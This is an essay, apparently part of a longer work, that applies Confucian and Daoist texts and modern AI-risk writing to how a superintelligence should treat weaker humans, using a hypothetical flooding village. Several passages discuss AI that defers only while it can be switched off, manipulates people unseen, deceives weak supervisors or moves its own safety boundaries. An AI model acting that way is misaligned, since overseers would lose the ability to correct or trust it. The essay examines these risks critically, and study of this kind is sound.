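The closest classical model of a strong party that defers to a weak one comes from relations between states. In *Mencius* 1B3, King Xuan asks how to deal with neighbouring kingdoms, and Mencius replies that only a humane ruler of a large state can serve a small one, as Tang, the founder of the Shang dynasty, served Ge and King Wen served the Kun tribes. A ruler of a small state needs only wisdom to serve a large one, as Gou Jian served Wu. The Chinese Text Project's translation describes the humane ruler as delighting in Heaven and the wise one as standing in awe of it. The *Daodejing* also advises large states to take the lower place.

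Mencius 1B3 describes a humane ruler of a large state who defers to a small one. This relationship fits a superintelligence better than the family does, because the large state is not related to the small one and has no need to fear it. Bell and Wang expect less of powerful states than Mencius does. They justify hierarchy between states by mutual benefit, as when Canada avoids antagonising the United States and saves on its military. A superintelligence might gain nothing comparable from people, and then only its own humaneness would restrain it. Mencius does not explain how to produce such a ruler, so for a machine, 1B3 supports a hope about character more than a design target.

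Mencius's examples of rulers who served other states also contain warnings. Gou Jian served Wu while he was weak and later destroyed it. A machine might likewise defer to people only while they can switch it off, and during that time it would look just like a humane one. Tang is more troubling because he is supposed to be the humane ruler. Mencius later tells King Xuan that Tang's campaigns against bad rulers began with Ge, the same small state he had served (1B11). Mencius approves, since Tang came to rescue the people from their rulers. A humane superintelligence could use the same reasoning to justify removing a village council.

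Mencius's advice about Yan is more useful to a designer. After King Xuan conquered that state, Mencius told him to keep it only if its people were pleased. After the king's troops killed and looted there, Mencius told him to return the captives, leave the treasures, consult the people of Yan, set up a ruler for them and withdraw. A machine that evacuated the village in an emergency could likewise consult the villagers, restore their council's authority and let them return, and testers could check whether it did.

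### Which grade of care people would receive

Mencius says in 7A45 that the cultivated person cherishes things without treating them with humaneness, and treats people with humaneness but not as parents. Chenyang Li, who has written on harmony and applied Confucian ethics to AI, reads these as three nested grades of care. Affection for family includes caring about people, and caring about people includes valuing things. The word for the lowest grade also suggests using things sparingly. Li would readily include AI in this grade, and he thinks people should care about the most advanced machines as they care about other people.

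If a superintelligence applied the same scheme to us, it might put us in the lowest grade. Mencius 3A4, which lists the five relationships, shows how little protection that grade gives. Before the people could farm, Shun put Yi in charge of fire, and Yi burned the forests and marshes until the animals fled. Mencius counts this as good government. Bell and Wang propose a similar rule for animals, and their example is the Cincinnati zookeepers who killed a gorilla that might have harmed a child. Bostrom compared humanity's future position with that of gorillas. A superintelligence that put us in this grade would clear the village if it needed the land, but it would avoid causing unnecessary suffering.

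How a superintelligence following Mencius 7A45 would treat humans depends on what "people" means in the passage. If it means human beings, they are owed humaneness whoever applies the rule, and a builder can write that into the specification. If it means one's own kind, a machine could treat other machines with humaneness and use humans sparingly. Li's reading of Mencius suggests a third answer, that "people" are beings of any species whose hearts cannot bear to see others suffer. Humans would then still count as people however intelligent the machine became, though a machine without compassion would not.

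Li also weakens this protection. He thinks Confucians can accept AIs as moral beings without treating them as equals, because the tradition recognises different levels of moral attainment. He counts this as an advantage over Kant's ethics, in which all rational beings have equal standing. But a superintelligence that considered itself more virtuous than people could use the same argument to give people a lower standing. A designer should therefore set a minimum standing that no judgement about attainment can lower, such as the inviolable worth that Metz finds in African ethics.

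*Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy* proposes starting from Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian who described the whole cosmos as a family. People would then be the machine's relatives, though perhaps distant ones. This agrees with Mencius's remark that humane people extend their love from those they cherish to those they do not (7B1). But distant relatives would still receive less love than close ones, and the machine would have to love someone to begin with.

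### Whether a machine without feeling can hold a role

Many Confucian scholars doubt that a machine can love anyone. Seok begins his account of the dispute with Confucius's saying that the cultivated person is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use. By that standard, a programmed Confucian would be a contradiction in terms. Seok also reports Sor-Hoon Tan's argument that AI lacks human relations, and that without them even an expert system of virtue only handles its users' transactions. Other critics raise the same problem about care robots and religious teaching.

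Zhu and his colleagues count a robot as morally competent if it acts well in the role people have assigned it. Kim and Strudler would give robots role obligations instead of rights, because they think roles make people and machines a team, while rights make them opponents. Seok thinks a Confucian AI is possible and that training could teach it the duties of particular roles, but he leaves open whether a machine could have the inner dedication that Confucians expect.

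Mencius can be cited both for and against trusting a machine because it has behaved well. In Eno's translation of 7A30, the sage kings Yao and Shun had virtue by nature, while the Five Hegemons only borrowed it. Mencius asks who would know that it was not theirs if they never gave it back. A machine that always acted well would pass this test. But he also said that a man who wants a fine reputation may give away a whole state and still show his true character over a basket of rice (7B11), and that small virtues do not prove a man trustworthy in great matters (7A34). Both warnings apply to anyone who tests a machine in one setting and relies on it in another.

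Li avoids the question of feeling by asking what people can build. He takes a "soft-heart approach" from Mencius and a "social wiring approach" from Xunzi, who thought people learn morality from society. In practice, the soft-heart approach is an overriding rule against causing harm, which he thinks suits machines that look after people. For many other machines he prefers specific rules, like traffic rules for driverless cars. He then combines the approaches in two principles, that advanced AI must have the benefit of humanity as its primary goal and that it must act according to rules based on that goal.

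A rule against harm is easier to build than a mother's love, although it is not compassion. Li wants people to make advanced AI as ethical as possible "as we see fit", which leaves the standard to the makers. He notes that armies are already developing machines designed to do harm. His machine may pursue some benefit of its own, but it exists mainly for human purposes. This makes it more like Bell and Wang's servant than a party in the mutual adjustment that Li calls harmony. Li calls any such proposal tentative.

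Whether a superintelligence has real feelings matters more in some roles than in others. The villagers can judge a minister by its advice and by whether it accepts the council's decision. But in the role of a mother or a child, a superintelligence is supposed to stay kind out of affection when nobody can make it behave, and if the affection is only an imitation, it might fail then.

### Remonstrance and the charge of hierarchy

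Critics object that role duties mainly protect the people at the top. Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, claims that the Confucian virtues ultimately uphold a patriarchal power structure. The Confucian texts provide evidence for this. In the Chinese Text Project's *Teng Wen Gong II*, Mencius admires the great man whom wealth cannot corrupt and force cannot bend, but calls compliance the way of wives and concubines (3B2). Among modern scholars, Sor-hoon Tan denies that the Confucian social order is inherently hierarchical, while Tongdong Bai thinks that Confucianism embraces a form of hierarchy, according to *Questions for Hierarchical Confucianism*.

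Confucians usually reply that inferiors have a duty to remonstrate, or object when a superior does wrong. Mencius quotes an old song saying that whoever restrains his prince loves his prince (1B4). He also ranks the people first, the state altars second and the ruler last, and says that a lord who endangers the altars should be replaced (7B14). When King Xuan asks whether a minister may kill his sovereign, Mencius answers that the tyrant Zhou had violated humaneness and righteousness so badly that he was a "mere fellow" and no longer a king (1B8).

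This is a good answer to the claim that Confucians always side with the superior. How much it protects people from a superintelligence depends on who holds which role. If the machine is the minister, it has a duty to object, but people make the final decision. If it is the ruler or the parent, people may object, but the machine decides whether they are right. Mencius could speak of removing tyrants because King Wu had three hundred chariots and three thousand warriors. People could not count on having such a force against a superintelligence, so they would have to secure the power to dismiss it before appointing it. The village could appoint the machine as an adviser for a fixed term that only the council could renew, and keep enough trained people to run the flood defences if the term was not renewed.

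## Daoist restraint and the case of a Daoist superintelligence

Most of the *Daodejing*'s advice to rulers is about what to stop doing. This appeals to people who fear a powerful machine with ambitious plans, because restraint (*wuwei*) would limit such a machine whatever role it held. But a strong party may leave a weak one alone because it respects the weaker party, doubts its own judgement, enjoys watching, or does not care. These motives would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary day in a village, but would lead to very different conduct during a flood.

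### The ruler whom people barely notice

The chapters of the *Daodejing* are short and cryptic, and they survive in variant versions. Eno (2010), in *Daodejing*, warns his students that a scholarly translation would have to analyse these variants at length. But the main advice to rulers is clear enough.

Chapter 17 of the *Daodejing* ranks rulers by how people regard them. People barely know the best ruler exists, love and praise the second, fear the third, and despise the worst. When the best ruler's work is done, the people say it happened *ziran* ("self-so"), which translators often render as "we did it ourselves". Hinton's AI mother would rank second, because her babies would love her.

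Chapter 57 gives a reason for ruling this way. Prohibitions make people poorer, and the more laws a state publishes, the more thieves it has. So the sage does nothing and keeps out of the people's business, and they transform themselves and grow rich. This is a claim about cause and effect, that people react to interference in ways the ruler did not foresee. A superintelligence might foresee the reactions and write a law that produced no thieves, in which case chapter 57 would give it no reason to hold back.

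Chapter 60 of the Daodejing compares governing a large state to cooking a small fish, which falls apart if the cook keeps turning it. According to the chapter, when a ruler follows the dao, spirits keep their power but do not harm people with it, and neither does the sage. A superintelligence that followed this chapter would likewise keep its power and do no harm with it, but people would still be unfree by Pettit's definition of freedom.

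In chapter 61 of the *Daodejing*, the large state takes the low position, like the lower reaches of a river into which other streams run. This resembles Mencius 1B3, where a humane large state serves a small one, but here the large state benefits from lowering itself. It wins over the small state, and the Chinese verb for "win over" can also mean "take". It wants to gather people in and rear them, and the verb for "rear" is also used of livestock. A superintelligence could follow chapter 61 exactly and be modest only because that is the easiest way to absorb everyone.

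Chapter 64 of the Daodejing is the most useful to a designer. In it, the sage helps all things to be self-so and does not dare to act. It also advises dealing with trouble before it appears, since a tree that fills a person's arms grew from a tiny shoot. This kind of restraint allows small, early steps that support what people are already doing. The word "dare" also suggests that the sage might be wrong.

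### Three deaths by kindness or improvement

The *Zhuangzi* contains three stories about what happens when the strong do not restrain themselves. *Zhuangzi's "Difference Stories" and Patient Moral Relativism* (Brys 2024) quotes all three in Brook Ziporyn's translation.

A seabird lands outside the capital of Lu. The marquis drives it to the temple in his chariot, has musicians perform the Nine Shao for it, and serves it the butcher's best meat. The bird is too distressed to eat or drink, and after three days it dies. The marquis had cared for it as he would care for himself, but it needed a forest to perch in and minnows to eat.

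Hundun, the emperor of the middle region, has no eyes, ears, nose or mouth. Two neighbouring emperors decide to repay his hospitality by giving him the seven openings that everybody else has. They drill one hole a day, and he dies on the seventh day.

Bo Le says he is good at managing horses. He brands, clips, bridles and pens them until about a quarter have died, then trains them with bit and whip until more than half have died. The survivors learn to wriggle out of the yoke and gnaw through the reins.

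Greater intelligence would prevent some of these deaths. The marquis meant well but misunderstood the seabird, and a machine that had studied seabirds would have fed it minnows. *Empathy in the Zhuangzi* treats the seabird and Hundun as examples of kindness that does not understand the other party, but a superintelligence might understand people very well. Bo Le's story is therefore the better warning, because he already knows a good deal about horses and this knowledge helps him break them. A superintelligence could likewise manage people expertly for its own purposes.

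### Treating others as they would wish

The philosopher Yong Huang has built an ethical theory on these stories. In *Respecting Different Ways of Life* (2010), he argues that the *Zhuangzi*, in which some readers find only scepticism, contains an ethics whose chief virtue is respect for ways of life other than one's own. He replaces the Golden Rule with what he calls the copper rule, which tells us to treat others as they would have us treat them. Whether an action is right then depends on the standards of the person it affects. He calls this patient moral relativism, where the "patient" is the person affected.

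The change matters more when the two parties are less alike. A machine might not mind being switched off for a century or having its memory edited. The Golden Rule would then allow it to do the same to the villagers, but the copper rule would forbid it because the villagers do mind.

People sometimes want things out of ignorance, or while drunk. Brys explains that Huang therefore counts only "rational desires". A desire is rational if the person knows the alternatives, can compare them, and has chosen on that basis. Huang (2023) later distinguished respect from toleration in *What's Wrong with Toleration*. Someone who tolerates a way of life objects to it but puts up with it, while someone with Zhuangzi's kind of respect has no objection, does not interfere, and helps people live in their own way when they need help.

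Brys doubts that the stories support the theory. He compares them with the passage about Lady Li, who wept when captors took her to Qin and later, in the king's palace, regretted her tears. Huang agrees that this passage is about life and death and contains no rule for treating people. Brys thinks the seabird story contains no such rule either. Confucius tells it because his student Yan Hui is going to lecture the ruler of Qi about ancient sages, and the lecture will not work. The moral is that the marquis chose a bad way to nourish a bird. Only the horse story contains an accusation, which is that Bo Le taught horses to deceive and steal. Brys seems right that the stories do not strictly prove the theory. A designer could still adopt the copper rule on its merits, but should not claim that the *Zhuangzi* plainly teaches it.

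Fraser (2021), in *Finding a Way Together*, reads the same passages as advice about skill. A competent person finds a path that both sides can follow. When a monkey keeper's animals object to three nuts in the morning and four in the evening, he gives them four and then three. He loses nothing and they are delighted. The marquis, by contrast, failed even at his own aim of honouring the bird. Fraser thinks treating people badly is clumsy, like pushing through a crowd when there is an easy way round. He accepts that this gives only a weak reason to treat others well.

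The reason might be even weaker for a superintelligence. Fraser considers the worry that powerful people could force the weak into "harmony" or indoctrinate them into accepting a low rank, and replies that forced harmony is not real and the conflict is likely to return. That is often true among humans, but a skilled enough machine could make sure the conflict never returned, and then forcing the villagers would not be clumsy. Huang's rule does better here because it forbids overriding people's informed wishes, however smoothly the machine could do it.

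### Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applied Daoism to superintelligence in *Humble Superintelligence*, a blog post of 9 January 2026. He had been reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider human extinction almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. Schwitzgebel thinks there is a significant chance of extinction but is less sure than they are, because the machines might turn out to be humanity's worthy descendants and because people might design them to be humble, cautious and multilateral.

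His model of humility is a professor teaching Kant to undergraduates. She knows far more than they do and could win any argument, but she allows that a student may be right on some point. She can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees with her. A superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view. It would only need to admit that it may be wrong, without pretending that people are its intellectual equals.

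A cautious machine takes a small step, waits to see how others react, and then thinks again, rather than simply doing what it thinks best. Engineers have tried to get similar behaviour by penalising side effects. Schwitzgebel argues for caution on the grounds that many standard theories of ethics and decision let each agent decide for the whole world. If one person is enough to bring about an outcome, a single dissenter can impose it on the 99 per cent who think it worse.

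Suppose a hundred superintelligences each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the village must go. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. If each must first persuade most of the others, the chance is close to zero. The calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent, but superintelligences trained on similar data may well make the same mistake.

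This is why it matters whom a multilateral machine consults. Schwitzgebel wants it to seek approval from humans and from superintelligences with different designs or goals. It may give people information and arguments, preferably on both sides, but it may not manipulate them. He adds that several superintelligences could not fully predict one another, since the only way to predict a rival may be to run all of its reasoning. So even a superintelligence would have reason to expect surprises. This fills the gap in chapter 57, at least in a world with more than one such machine.

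Schwitzgebel offers two precedents, Edmund Burke and Daoism. Burke, writing against the French Revolution, preferred slow change because old institutions have stood the test of time and sudden change has consequences nobody foresees. As Schwitzgebel interprets the ancient Daoists, the world's patterns, including life and death, are valuable in themselves, and no finite set of rules captures them. On this reading, people should not trust their own sense of what is best too much or push themselves on others. He then imagines a Daoist superintelligence that views humans "much as a nature lover views wild animals". It would value humans for being untamed and let nature take its course, even a painful one, without interfering for its own benefit or supposedly for theirs.

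Schwitzgebel says that designers could probably build humility into a superintelligence, but he does not explain how. Paul D'Ambrosio, a scholar of Daoism, doubts that anyone can write such attitudes in code. The post does describe behaviors a tester could look for, such as pausing after a small step or fairly presenting a case the system disagrees with.

### Ten years before the flood

With the flood still ten years away, chapter 64 supports modest help. The machine could help the villagers clear their drainage channels and plant the banks, but it would not build a huge levee nobody had asked for. Huang's rule also requires the machine to inform them. Their wish to stay counts as rational only if they know about the flood and the places they could move to, so a machine that withheld the forecast could not claim to respect that wish.

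Schwitzgebel's machine would publish the forecast, explain how it might be wrong, and ask AIs with other designs to criticise it. It might then suggest strengthening one stretch of bank for one season and ask the council afterwards whether to continue. This is close to what Confucian harmony would require, except that a harmonious machine would keep working towards a joint plan. A restrained machine would let the villagers ignore it, which some of them would find a relief.

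The nature lover's view already causes trouble here, because flooding is part of a river's natural behavior. If the machine values natural patterns for their own sake, including death, it has no clear reason to protect the village rather than let the river flood. It might even object when the villagers decide to build a levee themselves. The horse chapter of the *Zhuangzi* criticizes potters who force clay to match a compass, and a levee forces a river similarly. Somebody would have to tell the machine that what people choose matters more than what rivers do, because that doesn't follow from a love of wildness.

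### Scenery, or management that nobody sees

In the comments under *Humble Superintelligence*, a reader named Jared Harris separated two ideals that Schwitzgebel had combined. One is the social humility of a professor who tries to find some truth in a student's remark, which Harris considers good without qualification. The other, the Daoist attitude, would also limit the use of great power, but he thinks it is unstable. It could turn into preserving natural beauty even when the less powerful want something else, or into manipulating them from the background. To illustrate the second risk, he quotes the line from chapter 17 of the *Daodejing* in which people believe they did everything themselves. Schwitzgebel replied that he was inclined to agree with both points.

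An anonymous commenter, apparently Harris again, then called the Daoist path dangerous. The commenter found it very believable that an advanced AI would have the nature lover's attitude, which would give it almost unlimited licence to experiment on people or manage them. Schwitzgebel did not reply to this in the thread.

A Daoist has a reply to each charge. The *Zhuangzi* would condemn a machine that managed people, because it would be doing what Bo Le boasted of. Nor should the machine preserve people as scenery, because the self-so can change. In chapter 57 of the *Daodejing* the people transform themselves, and a machine that froze the village as it was in a good year would be interfering with that. If the villagers want to replace their old wooden houses with concrete flats, a consistent Daoist would let them.

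The horse chapter also supports the opposite conclusion. In its golden age, people live among the birds and beasts, wanting nothing in particular, until sages spoil them with ritual, music and morality. A superintelligence that accepted this history could decide that schools and hospitals had already damaged human nature, and remove them to let people recover. Fraser calls this part of the *Zhuangzi* "primitivist" and leaves it out of his account, but a builder who gave a machine the whole book would be including it.

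The charge of hidden management is harder to answer. People may barely notice a ruler because he does very little, or because he does a lot and hides it. Chapter 17 praises the ruler who does little, but his subjects can't tell which kind they have, and in both cases they will say they did it themselves. A superintelligence should therefore keep a public record of everything it does that affects the village. The villagers would then notice it more than the subjects in chapter 17 notice their ruler, but its builders should accept that loss.

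### Straw dogs

The opening of chapter 5 of the *Daodejing* suggests that restraint may be plain indifference. In the LibreTexts version, heaven and earth "are not ren" (humane) and treat all things as straw dogs, and the sage treats the people the same way. Straw dogs were ritual objects that, according to the *Zhuangzi*, people wrapped in embroidered cloth before the ceremony and walked on afterwards. A superintelligence modelled on this sage might leave the villagers alone because it did not care what happened to them.

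Wang Bi, a commentator of the third century CE, read the line more mildly. He took being humane to mean making and arranging things for others, which disturbs the way they would go by themselves. Heaven and earth do not do this, and they have no favourites. On this reading, chapter 5 repeats the advice against meddling, and it would also rule out a machine that put its makers' interests ahead of everyone else's. But a machine with no favourites could still do great harm to everyone.

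Critics have long complained that the early Daoists neglect human beings for the sake of an impersonal way. In *The Human and the Inhuman*, Nelson reconsiders this complaint and finds in the *Zhuangzi* an ethos of cultivating life and responding openly to things. In the *Daodejing*, compassion is the first of the three treasures in chapter 67, and the sage in chapter 27 is good at saving people and abandons nobody. These passages show that a Daoist can care about people, but not that restraint leads to care, so a builder who wants a superintelligence to have both has to specify care as well as restraint.

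The *Zhuangzi* does not clearly supply the missing care. Fraser thinks its approach to other people "is not driven by care or concern for others", though responding well to their situation may sometimes mean acting in their interest. In *The Ethics of Harmonizing with the Dao*, Schwitzgebel observes that the oldest part of the *Zhuangzi* contains little about any obligation to support others. He prefers a compromise between Zhuangzi and the Confucian Xunzi, in which each of us adds something unique to a magnificent world and supports others who contribute in their own ways.

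This compromise would give a superintelligence a reason to keep humanity, since the world would be less magnificent without us. It protects individual people less. A machine that cared about the richness of the world might accept the loss of one village if something equally interesting replaced it. The image of the straw dogs also raises a worry about Schwitzgebel's idea that the machines might be our worthy descendants. They could honour people as their ancestors and still discard them, as straw dogs are discarded after a ceremony.

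### A people without knowledge

Two more chapters would be alarming in a machine's specification. In LibreTexts' translation of chapter 3, the sage governs the people by the rule "Empty their minds and fill their bellies". He keeps them free of knowledge and desire and makes sure the clever do not dare to act. In chapter 65, the ancient followers of the dao kept the people simple because people who know too much are hard to govern. A superintelligence that followed this advice could keep the villagers fed and entertained without ever telling them about the flood.

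Defenders of the *Daodejing* answer that the ruler gives up cleverness too, so nobody is supposed to outwit anybody. Chapter 65 condemns anyone who governs by cleverness as a robber of the state, and in chapter 20 the speaker says he has the mind of a fool.

A superintelligence could not easily join in this arrangement. In *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human*, the philosopher Robin R. Wang (2026) starts from chapter 41, where the bright dao appears dim. People can stop short of a conclusion, or leave something unexplained because explaining it would distort it. Wang thinks machines cannot choose to dim themselves in this way because their designers build them to reduce uncertainty. She may underestimate designers, who can train a system to hold back an answer. But the system would still have the answer. If the villagers gave up their knowledge while the machine kept its own, following chapter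 65 would let the machine dominate them.

Leaving out chapters 3 and 65 creates a problem. In the *Daodejing*, people will order themselves if the ruler leaves them alone, but these people want very little. Those in chapter 80 can hear the next state's roosters but never visit. Modern villagers want clinics, jobs and flood insurance, and they quarrel over who pays. They may still manage well without interference, but the *Daodejing* gives little reason to think so.

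### Boundaries instead of wildness

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defends non-interference without appealing to wildness. He focuses mainly on how people should treat AIs and others whose values differ from their own. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he asks what makes people nicer than Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone to get the material.

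One of his cases puts a human in the superintelligence's position. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being stuck inside a computer belonging to aliens who move far more slowly than he does and disagree with him about what their society should be like. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman, being nice, would not slaughter them all on his way out. To Carlsmith, being nice means giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it, so the aliens' desire not to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

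Carlsmith then changes the aliens into peaceful paperclip makers, who don't suffer but aren't very happy either. He finds it plausible that their factories are their own business and that Fridman should mostly leave them alone, although he likes fun much more than paperclips. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do within their own space a "meddling preference".

A nature lover would have no reason to spare the paperclip factories, which are neither wild nor beautiful. The reason for a stronger party's restraint matters to people who might one day depend on it. If a machine protects a village because it finds village life charming, the villagers must stay charming to keep its protection. They don't have to if the machine instead respects their claim to run their own lives, and they can object when it breaks that rule. A nature lover owes the animals no such explanation.

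Carlsmith thinks respect includes helping others on their own terms, as well as keeping out, when we give up little by doing so. This brings him close to Huang. He also allows people to cross a boundary to prevent serious harm, such as child abuse in a private home. He admits that the details are unsettled, including whether wild animals have rights to their territory and when something becomes someone's, which the village would need to decide about the river.

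Boundaries also protect people less than they might hope. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of humans who love paperclips and become richer and more capable than everyone else. They never steal or kill, and other people keep ample, secure space, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. He considers this a catastrophic waste, though very different from an invasion. Villagers living beside a superintelligence like this would keep their homes but have almost no say in what happened outside their village.

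In another essay in the same series, which bears on hidden management, Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis contrasts old birds teaching young birds to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. He uses the word "Tao" for an objective morality that he found in all cultures, not for Daoism in particular. Carlsmith thinks Lewis is too quick to see tyranny in every influence on other people's values. He accepts that breaking into a woman's house while she sleeps and altering her brain against her wishes looks like tyranny. But small children have no settled values to respect, and adults are still partly unformed. A machine that talked with the villagers for ten years would change what they wanted even if it tried not to. This is also a problem for Huang, because a villager's desire can pass his test for rationality after the machine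 has shaped it.

### The night the river comes

The villagers have listened to the forecast, thought about it and stayed. In the tenth year, the river overflows at two in the morning, while most of them are asleep, and the machine has boats it could use to rescue them.

If a Daoist superintelligence views the villagers as a nature lover views wild animals, it should probably watch the flood without intervening. A nature lover who lets a flood destroy a fox's den is not being cruel by this standard, because floods are part of the nature she values. But the villagers, unlike the fox, can ask for help. A superintelligence that heard them and did nothing would lack the social humility that Harris valued in the professor.

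Schwitzgebel's advice to take a small step and wait would also drown people if the machine applied it mechanically. But the reason for caution is that whoever acts may be wrong and should leave room to correct the mistake. Caution therefore favours evacuating people, because a villager put in a boat unnecessarily can go home in the morning, while a drowning can't be undone. Humility favours it too, since the machine may be as wrong about standing back as about stepping in. The machine should also have asked the council years earlier what to do on such a night.

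Huang's idea of respect includes helping people when they need it, and most of the villagers plainly do. Choosing to live by the river didn't mean they chose to drown. One old man, though, has lived in his house all his life, knows the danger, and has said every spring that he would rather die there than leave. He wakes, looks at the water and refuses the boat. By Huang's test his desire is rational, so the machine should leave him there, with a life jacket and a boat tied within reach. If he changes his mind and calls out, it should fetch him at once.

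Builders should not let the machine treat a prediction that he would thank it later as a reason to take him by force. Lady Li did regret her tears once she had dined at the palace, but a superintelligence could expect, or arrange, that sort of gratitude from nearly everyone. The same prediction would have justified clearing the village ten years ago.

The old man's four-year-old granddaughter is asleep upstairs. She has made no informed choice about the risk from the river, so his refusal does not cover her. Carlsmith's exception for serious harm applies, and the machine should carry her out even if her grandfather objects. In the morning it should leave the boats with the council, which still decides whether to rebuild.

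## Proposals to build a superintelligence that lives in harmony with people

Yi Zeng has made the fullest attempt to turn harmony into something engineers can build. He directs the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing and runs a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that models parts of the brain in software. Zeng, who compares early AI to a child, has published with his colleagues principles for machines and for people, a theory of how a machine could come to care about people, and experiments that try out parts of the theory on small simulated agents.

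### From Harmonious AI to models of character

Zeng led the drafting of the Harmonious AI Principles, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences supported. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) traces the idea to Confucian harmony. He extends that harmony from the self, the family and the government to races and countries, and then to humans and AI. His slogan, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", is close to *Analects* 13.23. But he also describes the Japanese ideal of *wa* as "peaceful unity and conformity within a social group", which Yan Ying would have called sameness. A builder would need to know whether the machine should aim for harmony that keeps differences or for conformity.

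Harmony became a principle in Chinese AI policy documents in 2019. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, published that May with Zeng as lead author, use "Harmony and Cooperation" to mean cooperation among disciplines, sectors and regions to prevent a malicious AI race. In June a national expert committee issued eight governance principles. The first is "Harmony and friendliness" in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) and "Harmony and Human-friendly" in the English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). It requires AI development to serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote "human-machine harmony".

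The committee does not define this harmony. AI has to conform to human values and, under the fifth principle, become steadily more controllable, but people do not have to adjust to AI. Such an AI is closer to Bell and Wang's servant than to a party in Chenyang Li's mutual adjustment. These are reasonable demands to make of today's systems, but they give no guidance on a machine that people could no longer control.

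In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng offers three models for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence: the Confucian exemplary person (*junzi*), the Daoist true person (*zhenren*), whom he describes as "a man of pure soul", and the Buddha. If villagers living by a river had a flawed plan to stay there, a machine modeled on the exemplary person might keep telling them what was wrong with the plan, while one modeled on the true person might tell them once and leave them alone. A builder who wanted to combine all three models in one machine would have to decide which to follow when they disagree.

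### Duties for machines, for people and for both

In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) hope for a "sustainable symbiotic society" of at least nine forms of life. Its core members would be ordinary humans, humans with technology such as brain-computer interfaces, digital copies of humans, AGI and superintelligence. The paper defines AGI and superintelligence as alive, unlike present AI, but gives no argument for this.

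| Whom the principles bind | Principles |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Nature-inspired humanization; artificial consciousness; artificial emotion; empathy and altruism; safety; respect for privacy; avoiding bias and misunderstanding of humans; enabling human transformation; common morality and ethics; constraint mechanisms, including law; protection of their own existence |
| Humans | Respect for life; empathy; respect for the privacy of AI; avoiding bias and discrimination; creators' responsibility; legal adaptation |
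| Both | Respecting one another's values, rights and free choices; accepting different kinds and levels of intelligence; cooperating and reconciling conflicting interests; building trust through communication; protecting the natural world and seeking ways of living together that benefit every form of life |

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adopts the lists of principles for humans and for both humans and machines. It gives seven principles from the machines' list as examples, leaving out humanization, consciousness, emotion and human transformation.

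These lists come closer to mutual adjustment than the committee's principle does. Under them, humans must not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for human benefit, unless those groups pose an extreme risk to human existence. Machines must not deceive other beings or take away their choices on the grounds that those beings are less intelligent. The more intelligent party also has to find ways of communicating that suit the less intelligent one, so the village's machine has to explain its forecast in terms the council can follow.

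The lists are less helpful when two principles conflict. The safety principle forbids a superintelligence to harm humans or to "sit back and watch humans being harmed", while the first shared principle requires it to respect people's right to make their own choices. The old man who refuses the boat has made his choice and will probably drown. Zeng, Lu and Sun do not rank the two principles, so their document could be used to justify either dragging him out or leaving him there.

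They also expect a superintelligence to have far more empathy and altruism than we do, because by definition it surpasses humans in every cognitive ability. A more capable mind will probably be better at working out what people feel, but that doesn't make it altruistic, since swindlers are good at this too. Altruism depends on the goals for which the machine uses its understanding, and those goals don't follow from the definition of superintelligence.

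### Oversight from outside

Zeng and colleagues no longer rely on greater intelligence to make AI kinder. They address "superalignment", the problem of keeping systems much smarter than humans in line with human intentions. With human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like. This fails when the raters can't judge the answers. Researchers have tried using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI. In one experiment, GPT-4 recovered much of its ability when supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. But a stronger model may deceive a weaker supervisor, and a superintelligence may see no reason to keep accepting supervision.

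These proposals combine outside oversight with the machine's own motives. For oversight, an automated system would look for places where the machine's values differ from people's, then find and correct the cause. Other AI tools would attack the machine to expose hidden faults, and humans would make the final decisions. The overseers would use different safeguards at each stage of development and keep updating them as human values and the machine's abilities change.

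The plan assumes tools that can read a machine's values, but scientists largely cannot do this even for today's systems. Rost's problem about unequal minds would also recur with the automated auditor, because people would have to trust it without being able to fully check its work.

Some of the details would weaken human control further. Zeng and colleagues want the oversight process to correct human biases as well as the machine's, and they want AI that can rebuild its own safety boundaries. Such an AI could move a boundary that protects people. They also call for "inviolable red lines", but the two proposals are compatible only if someone decides which lines the AI may never move, and the paper mentions human safety only as an example.

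### From a sense of self to altruism

In the inner part of the plan, the machine first develops a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, remembering its own experience and recognising that its actions affect others. It then develops theory of mind, the ability to tell itself apart from others and infer what they think and want. The third step is affective empathy, in which the machine shares others' feelings. Moral intuition and reasoning are supposed to grow from this, and finally altruism, so that the machine helps people without being told to.

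Zeng and colleagues take the sequence from an account of how morality evolved, in which mammals' care for their offspring gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Mencius also thought that people learn to care at home and then extend their care outward. But both accounts start with relatives, and a superintelligence's closest relatives might be other machines. If its care weakened with distance, as human care does, it could care much less about people than about those machines.

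Under the plan, builders would give AI a self and empathy now, while people can still control it, much as parents teach a small child. As the AI grew stronger, it would keep its concern for weaker beings because it had learned that concern from its own experience. This is the most important claim in the plan, and researchers need to test it by checking whether the concern lasts as systems become much more capable.

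Theory of mind alone is dangerous, because a machine that understands what people believe can also deceive them. The proposals also don't rely on the machine's own sense of justice in a moral dilemma, because it may not match what people would choose. Oversight therefore sets the limits and priorities, while empathy is meant to make the machine understand why they matter.

### Wang Yangming's diagnosis

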